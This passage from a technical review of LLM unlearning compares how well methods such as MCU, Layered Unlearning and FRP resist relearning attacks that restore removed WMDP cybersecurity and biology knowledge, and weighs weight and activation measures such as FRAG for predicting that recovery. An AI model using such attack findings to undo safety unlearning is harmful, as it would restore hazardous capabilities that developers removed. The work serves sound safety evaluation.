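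MCU's advantage remains when forget accuracy is matched, so the difference in starting scores didn't cause it. The MCU checkpoints had also been through more unlearning, with more than twice as many steps on cybersecurity, but the main results suggest that continuing would not have made the other model equally resistant. In those results, unlearning without MCU went further, to a forget score of 20.2%, and the post-attack score was still 37.2%.

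Each subject has only one matched pair, and Xiao and colleagues don't give MMLU scores for these checkpoints. They also had the attack results for every checkpoint before choosing which to compare, so they had some room to choose a favourable pair. *Compared to What?* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the selection rule in advance. It uses the earliest checkpoint whose forget accuracy is at most 15%, whose retain accuracy is at least 80% of the original model's, and whose perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary sentences) is at most 1.2 times the original's. It also includes a control fine-tuned on entities that the model never learned about, to separate recovery from the general effects of fine-tuning.

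An older method adjusts the model instead of choosing a checkpoint. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) averages the weights of the unlearned and original models, varying the proportions until performance on retained material reaches a chosen level. This gives fine control over utility but is less suitable for relearning tests, because the mixture contains some of the original weights and may relearn faster for that reason alone.

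### Scores near chance and small question sets

Two models with the same forget accuracy may not have forgotten equally when both scores are close to chance. Sondej and Yang found that a model's probability of writing out the harmful answer kept falling after its multiple-choice accuracy had levelled off. Two models at 24% could therefore suppress the answer to very different degrees, and the matched checkpoints may well differ in this way because of MCU's extra steps. However, Sondej and Yang found that the extra forgetting in their experiment added little tamper resistance. Matching the models on written answers as well would be a better check.

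A model at 20.2% gives the correct option less probability than the 25% of an even split, so it has probably learned to avoid some correct answers. An attack that only removed this tendency would raise the score to 25% without recovering any useful knowledge. Measuring from 25% instead of from the clean scores changes the recovered shares in the main comparison from 45% to 37% for MLP Breaking with CIR, and from 18% to 20% with MCU added. The share is still lower with MCU, but by a smaller margin.

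The realistic minimum may also be above 25%. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a check of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions, 20 of which tested harmless knowledge. A model that kept the harmless knowledge and lost the rest should do better than chance. If it scored 58% on those 20 questions, as the original Gemma 2 model did on the whole test, and guessed on the others, its total would be

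(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

Xiao and colleagues used a filtered set of questions, so this figure may not apply exactly. But if it is roughly right, the model that finished at 28.5% recovered no hazardous knowledge that the test could detect, and may have lost some harmless knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can also guess the answers to some WMDP questions. Sondej and Yang suspect that such guessing explains part of the recovery in their own tests. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which an attack raised accuracy (52%), compared with 1 of the other 7 (14%). This difference is suggestive, but there are far too few questions to be sure.

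Small samples weaken the whole comparison. A fifth of the 203 cybersecurity questions is about 41, and a fifth of the 144 biology questions is about 29. If each answer were scored right or wrong, one biology question would be worth 3.4 points, and the matched biology checkpoints differ by only 4.2. Average probabilities fluctuate less than counts of correct answers, but 29 questions are still a small sample of the subject. Some results are also erratic. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of directions that MCU removes from 2 to 4, the post-attack biology score fell from 36.7% to 24.3%.

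The small question sets can't plausibly account for the 27-point gap between MLP Breaking with and without CIR and SAM. The evidence for MCU is weaker but fairly consistent. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, adding MCU lowered the post-attack scores for both WMDP subjects by 5 to 9 points. These tests reused the same questions, though, so they don't show whether the result would hold on other questions.

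A relearning attack can do more than restore what unlearning removed. In one biology result, the original model scored 64.0%, but the model unlearned with gradient ascent reached 69.0% after the attack, a recovered share of 114%. The attack may have taught the model something about the subject or the style of the answers. It may also have made the model more confident, which raises the average probability of the correct option even if the model gets no more questions right. Taking the highest point on the curve biases the score further upward. Running the same attack on the original model, as Deeb and Roger's recovery rate requires, would show how much these effects matter, but Xiao and colleagues don't report that result. The same effects may explain part of the rise in the other post-attack scores.

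### Layered Unlearning

CIR and MCU try to avoid changing features that many facts share. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that ordinary unlearning creates one "inhibitor", a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so an attacker who removes it by fine-tuning on some of the facts also recovers the rest. Their method tries to create several inhibitors that cover different facts.

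It divides the forget set into parts and unlearns them in stages. With three parts, A, B and C, the stages are:

1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while keeping C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The model also trains on ordinary retain material throughout. The first stage should produce an inhibitor specific to A, because a general one would damage B and C. An attacker who later trains on C should remove the inhibitor from the last stage but leave the one that covers A.

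In a toy classification task with two parts, A and B, retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but only 30% after layered unlearning. Retraining on A restored accuracy on B to 93% after ordinary unlearning and 96% after layered unlearning, so layered unlearning gave no protection in that direction.

Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr-7B, using RMU for each stage. They attacked the models by training them on multiple-choice questions or on text about the same facts. Models trained with ordinary and layered RMU had equal MMLU scores, 57% for the WMDP models and 58% for those that unlearned the event dates.

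| Facts | Attacker trains on | Tested on | Method | Clean forget score | After training on questions | After training on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event dates | C | A | RMU | 30% | 54% | 58% |
| Event dates | C | A | Layered RMU | 29% | 29% | 32% |
| WMDP | C | A | RMU | 27% | 43% | 50% |
| WMDP | C | A | Layered RMU | 15% | 26% | 36% |
| WMDP | C | B | RMU | 24% | 39% | 44% |
| WMDP | C | B | Layered RMU | 24% | 34% | 42% |
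| WMDP | A | C | RMU | 33% | 45% | 49% |
| WMDP | A | C | Layered RMU | 33% | 50% | 54% |

On the event dates, the two models' clean forget scores for part A differ by 1 point and their MMLU scores are equal, but training on text about part C leaves the models 26 points apart. On WMDP, layering also helps most on part A, where layered RMU started well below chance. For part B, where the clean scores are equal, layering lowered the post-attack score by only 5 points after training on questions and 2 after training on text. For part C, it made relearning easier.

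The order of the parts therefore matters a lot. An attacker who has facts from part A can recover the later parts with little resistance, and a developer can't know which facts an attacker will have. With SimNPO, a relative of NPO, layering worked in both directions. Training on questions from C raised accuracy on A to 42%, compared with 52% without layering, and training on A raised accuracy on C to 41% instead of 50%.

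Qian and colleagues found that training on ordinary text was generally a stronger attack than training on questions for the WMDP models that used RMU. When the attacker trained on later parts and the test covered earlier ones, switching from questions to text raised the layered model's score by 10 points on average. They suggest that text restores the model's internal representations more directly. After training on text from both B and C, accuracy on part A of WMDP recovered to 47% in the layered model and 54% in the ordinary one, so most of the protection was gone. On the event dates, text had no such advantage over questions against the layered model.

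Layering also takes more computation and needs careful tuning at every stage. The model has to distinguish every pair of parts, and the number of pairs grows from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten. Qian and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their attacks, so a better-tuned attack might recover more. They also didn't try fine-tuning on unrelated text, which was enough to defeat circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*.

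## Weight measurements that separate models with equal clean scores

Every comparison so far has needed a relearning attack to tell two matched models apart. Running these attacks is slow for a developer choosing among hundreds of checkpoints, and the results cover only the attacks that someone tried. But the developer also has the reference model and can compare its weights and activations with the unlearned model's. Several teams have looked for a difference that predicts how readily a model will relearn.

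### How far the weights move

The simplest candidate is the distance between the two sets of weights:

distance = ‖θ_u − θ_0‖ = √( sum of the squared changes in all the weights )

θ_0 and θ_u are the weights of the reference model and the unlearned model. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) propose in *From Dormant to Deleted* that models relearn easily when unlearning has not moved their weights far enough.

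They tested this on small image classifiers, where the forget set is an exact list of pictures and training an oracle takes only a few hours. The main model was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights and sorts pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The main forget set was 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes. The pictures had to be atypical because a model can recognise an ordinary aeroplane without having seen that particular picture. The oracle classified slightly under half of the 500 correctly.

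Several unlearned models also scored around 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the retain set alone. The oracle's accuracy on the forgotten pictures didn't change, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% for three of the methods: random labels, circuit breaking, and SCRUB, which trains a model to make different predictions from the original on forget examples. The fine-tuning used none of the 500 pictures and didn't help the oracle, so these models must have kept some information about the pictures. A simple privacy test, which uses a model's errors to guess whether a picture was in its training data, didn't detect this. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the oracle, where chance is 50%.

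The three vulnerable methods had moved the weights only a short distance. Two older methods, which fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights, had moved them farther and resisted better. Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for a barrier between the two models by testing mixtures of their weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_0 + t θ_u

The mixture is the reference model at t = 0 and the unlearned model at t = 1. Accuracy collapsed partway between the reference model and the oracle, but not between the reference model and the SCRUB model.

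Siddiqui and colleagues turned these observations into three methods. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set with an extra loss term that rewards distance from the original weights. Connectivity-based fine-tuning creates a barrier by making the weights halfway between the new and original models perform badly. The first two methods resisted relearning best. The third created a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights less and was less resistant, so they consider distance a more reliable predictor of resistance than barrier size.

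A test on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution pictures, includes two models with similar clean scores. SCRUB and Weight Dist Reg had forget accuracies of 85.7% and 84.4%, and test accuracies of 85.8% and 83.7%. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised SCRUB's forget accuracy to 93.4% and lowered Weight Dist Reg's to 73.9%. But neither model had forgotten much before this attack, since both scored well above the oracle's forget accuracy of 67.5%.

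The methods that resisted best also had the lowest test accuracy, so some of their resistance may come from general damage. When Siddiqui and colleagues reused their settings on ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable. They suspect that badly chosen settings were the cause, which is plausible, but a developer without an attack to test with wouldn't have noticed the problem.

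### Why distance is not enough

Chen and colleagues object that random damage also moves the weights. They added noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, until the distance from the original was about 404. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was still 56.2%, compared with 58.3% for a reference model without the noise, and fell to 53.5% after fine-tuning on retain data. The noised model had hardly forgotten anything, yet it looks very robust when judged by distance and by the change under attack.

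This example is weaker evidence against the distance theory than it seems, because the clean forget score already shows that the model has not forgotten. Adding noise is also the first step of Weight Distortion, which did resist relearning after fine-tuning repaired the model. Distance also ranks models badly when they have forgotten something, which is a more serious problem. In the TOFU experiments with LLaMA-3.2-3B and ten authors to forget, the oracle's weights were 5.0 from the reference model's. Selective pruning, an older method that removes whole neurons, moved the weights 191.7. After training on forget and retain data together, the pruned model's extraction strength (ES) rose by 0.275, whereas the oracle's rose by 0.016.

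The barrier test was no better at separating the models. Chen and colleagues ran it on 46 unlearned versions of the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 42 had no barrier, although they differed widely in how much they relearned.

### The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap

Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights move than how far they move. Their measure, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), is high if unlearning mostly changed weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text. The calculation has five steps:

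1. Run the reference model on 128 passages of forget text and 128 of retain text. Each weight multiplies one input, so record how strong that input is on each kind of text. Call the two strengths x_f and x_r.
2. For each weight w, calculate its forget-critical importance, F = |w| · x_f / x_r, and its retain-critical importance, R = |w| · x_r / x_f. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.)
3. Calculate the squared update, D = (new weight − old weight)².
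4. Calculate two cosine similarities over all the weights, A_f = cos(F, D) and A_r = cos(R, D). Each is 1 if the two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap.
5. Subtract: FRAG = A_f − A_r.

Take a toy model with four weights, each of size 1:

| Weight | Input on forget text | Input on retain text | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
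| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |

Both F and R have a length of √(16 + 1 + 1 + 0.0625) = 4.25. If unlearning changes only the first weight, by 1, then D is (1, 0, 0, 0). A_f is 4 / 4.25 = 0.94 and A_r is 0.25 / 4.25 = 0.06. The table compares this update with two others:

| Update | Distance | A_f | A_r | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change weight 1 by 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Change all four weights by 0.5 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
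| Change weight 4 by 2 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 | −0.88 |

The first two updates move the weights equally far, but only the first has a positive FRAG. The last update moves them farthest and has the lowest FRAG, because it damages a weight that the model needs for retain text. The example also shows why Chen and colleagues subtract A_r. The even update has a fairly high A_f. Random noise in the Qwen model did too, and ranking by A_f alone would have put it above their best unlearning method.

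FRAG should work because each weight's gradient is proportional to its input, as in the updates that CIR filters. A weight whose input is near zero on the attacker's text therefore hardly changes. If the attacker has only retain text, changes to weights that respond mainly to forget text should survive. *RepSelect* (2026) and Xiao and colleagues also argue that where a change is made matters, because relearning acts mostly along high-variance directions.

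Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens if the attacker also has forget text, which reactivates those inputs. The argument also covers only small changes, since longer training can alter the inputs themselves.

### Pruning the weights that matter most for forget text

Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) applies the same idea as an unlearning method. Within each row of an MLP weight matrix, it ranks the weights by F, by R and by size, then combines the ranks:

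score = rank(F) − β · rank(R) + λ · rank(|w|)

The method sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3% of each row. A larger β gives more protection to weights that are critical for retained knowledge. λ shifts the selection towards large weights, because removing tiny ones would change little.

Selective pruning is a useful control because it also sets weights to zero. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaMA-3.2-1B with 20 TOFU authors to forget, choosing settings that moved the weights almost equally far (122.8 for FRP and 120.1 for selective pruning). After training on forget and retain data, ES rose by 0.049 for FRP and 0.144 for selective pruning, so the distance the weights moved can't explain the difference. But the two models aren't a matched pair, because FRP started with a lower ES (0.054 against 0.131) and had lower utility (0.366 against 0.499).

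Comparing models at equal utility addresses part of this problem. When Chen and colleagues adjusted RMU and FRP to a utility of about 0.52, the same attack raised ES by 0.304 for RMU and 0.156 for FRP. Across several utility levels and forget set sizes, the increase for FRP was about a fifth to a half of the increase for RMU.

However, FRP substantially reduces utility. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU kept it at 78.2%. FRP lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, still far above chance, and fine-tuning on retain data left it at 41.7%. The same fine-tuning raised the RMU model's cybersecurity accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%. FRP also slows relearning more than it prevents it. After ten passes over TOFU's forget and retain data, the 1B FRP model had an ES of 0.752, close to NPO's 0.820 and about twice the oracle's.

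### How well FRAG predicts recovery

Chen and colleagues compared FRAG with distance on 30 unlearned TOFU models that had kept reasonable utility. These came from five methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of LLaMA model. For each model, they calculated the rise in ES after one pass over the forget and retain data, which is the hardest case for FRAG's rationale. They then used Spearman correlations to compare how the models ranked on FRAG or distance with how they ranked on this rise. A perfect predictor would score −1, because a higher FRAG or distance should mean a smaller rise.

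| Models | FRAG | Distance | FRAG, without FRP | Distance, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sizes | −0.78 | −0.36 | −0.74 | −0.10 |
| 1B only | −0.92 | −0.56 | −0.85 | −0.36 |
| 3B only | −0.72 | −0.17 | −0.71 | +0.13 |

The columns without FRP are included to avoid circularity, since FRP chooses weights by nearly the same formula that FRAG uses to score them. Without FRP, distance loses most of its predictive power, while FRAG keeps nearly all of its own.

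But the scores for individual models in the paper's appendix don't reproduce this result. For the 24 models without FRP, they give a correlation of −0.10 for distance, which matches the table, but only about −0.30 for FRAG. The appendix rounds FRAG to a few digits, but even allowing for rounding, the correlation could be no stronger than −0.38. The published correlations may come from a different version of the scores. The −0.74 is hard to rely on until someone explains the discrepancy.

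Most of FRAG's success also comes from separating pruned models from the rest. Gradient difference, NPO and RMU are dense methods, which make small changes to many weights, and their FRAG scores are hundreds of times lower than FRP's. Chen and colleagues say that FRAG ranks dense methods only coarsely, but the appendix scores give a correlation of just 0.09 over the 18 dense models, so it barely ranks them.

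FRAG therefore fails on RMU and NPO, which had nearly equal clean scores on LLaMA-3.2-3B although RMU relearned far more. Their average distances from the reference model, 1.49 for RMU and 1.51 for NPO, are too close to distinguish them. RMU's FRAG score is 0.007% and NPO's is 0.002%, so the model that relearned more has the slightly better score. FRP's FRAG score is 3.7%.

Chen and colleagues don't give a FRAG score for the oracle. That score would be a good test, because the oracle resists relearning better than any of the unlearned models. The oracle comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which changes weights densely, so its FRAG may well be low. They also tried four other measures of a weight's importance, whose correlations on the 1B models ranged from +0.57 to −0.84, compared with −0.92 for the one they adopted. Choosing the best of five measures on the same data used to judge it makes the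 result look somewhat better than it would on new models.

### Drift in the activations

Other researchers compare what happens inside the two models when they process the same text. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) sorts the outcomes of unlearning by whether relearning restores the forget score and whether the model also loses what it should have kept. Forgetting is reversible if the forget score returns almost to its original level, and catastrophic if the retain score collapses as well.

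They compared models before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, using four kinds of measurement:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between the directions along which a layer's activations vary most in the two models.
- PCA shift is how far the activations move, on average, within the plane of the original model's two main directions.
- Centered kernel alignment compares the overall structure of the activations, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for nearly identical.
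- Fisher information is the average squared gradient for each weight, which reflects how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight.

Mean PCA distance summarises drift by averaging the size of the PCA shift over all layers. In a two-layer model whose layers shifted by (3, 4) and (0, 1), the sizes would be 5 and 1, so the mean PCA distance would be 3.

The main experiments applied gradient ascent, NPO, random labels and variants of these to Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open Chinese models. A single round of unlearning on scientific abstracts and computer code barely changed Yi-6B's activations, and relearning often restored its accuracy. Xu and colleagues then simulated 100 deletion requests in a row, using gradient ascent at three learning rates. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

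| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance | Forget accuracy after relearning | Retain accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 1.8% |

All three models had collapsed before relearning, but only the one with the largest drift failed to recover. Random labels produced two models with more closely matched clean scores. At the two higher learning rates, forget accuracy was 0.1% and 0.0%, and retain accuracy was 0.4% and 0.0%. Relearning raised forget accuracy to 80.8% in the first model but only 4.3% in the second.

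These pairs show that models with equal scores can have very different internal states, but the pairs have little to do with removing knowledge. The models that didn't recover could no longer do anything, and relearning didn't restore their retain accuracy either. Their large drift was a sign of a broken network. A developer could reject such a model without measuring activations, because its retain score was already zero.

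A more relevant test used WAGLE, which restricts unlearning to the most influential weights. After 50 unlearning requests with WAGLE and gradient difference, Yi-6B scored 37.8% on the forget set and 55.9% on the retain set. Relearning on half of the retain set raised forget accuracy to only 46.9%, a recovered share of 22%. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", but the attacker had no forget data, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

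This case also shows a problem with using drift as a predictor. The WAGLE model's mean PCA distance was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 of the gradient ascent model that recovered completely after training on forget data. The two models faced different attacks, so no single drift threshold could have predicted both outcomes. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their claim to a fixed attack budget and data source.

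*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) offers some further support for drift as a predictor. It compared two versions of RMU on TOFU, and the version that moved the activations for forget text farther had a lower ES after relearning. But the two versions also used different optimizers, so the larger shift may not be the reason. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, which measures the relative change in Fisher information, also found that methods with similar forgetting can change a model's internals very differently. However, it treats a large change only as evidence that the model's structure has changed, not as proof that the knowledge is gone.

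### From correlation to cause

A weight measurement can correlate with slower relearning across unlearning methods without affecting relearning. Methods that move the weights far also tend to damage the model, train for longer or use larger learning rates, and any of these could slow relearning.

Distance alone can't be the cause. The neurons within an MLP block have no natural order, so a developer could shuffle them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing any output. The weights might end up very far from the originals, but the model would relearn exactly as before. Shuffling only the neurons that respond mainly to forget text would probably raise FRAG in the same way. This wouldn't happen by accident, but a developer could do it to get a good score.

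Interventions are better evidence than correlations. Weight Dist Reg increases distance and FRP targets forget-critical weights. Both usually made relearning harder, but both also lowered utility. A cleaner experiment would apply one unlearning method several times, choosing different weights each time while keeping the distance and both clean scores equal. FRP and selective pruning come closest to this, but their clean scores differ too much.

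To replace an attack, a predictor would have to rank models whose clean scores already match, including models unlearned by the same method. It should also rate a retrained oracle as resistant. Researchers would have to fix its formula and threshold before testing it on new methods, models and subjects. Results from one dataset may not carry over to another. *UNO* (2025) found that every unlearned image generator it tested regained less of the forgotten material than a retrained oracle when the data were handwritten digits, but more when they were celebrity faces.

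The predictor would also have to work for strong attacks. Chen and colleagues' correlations are for a single pass at one learning rate. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested them on 255 others. None of the unlearning methods it tested could prevent relearning when the search over learning rates was wide enough. A measure that correctly ranks models after a weak attack might therefore predict only which of them will fail first.

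For now, these measurements are most useful for deciding which models to attack. FRAG takes about 25 seconds to calculate for a 1B model, while Chen and colleagues' shortest attack takes about half an hour. That difference matters to a developer screening hundreds of checkpoints, but half an hour is little time to spend testing the one it plans to release.
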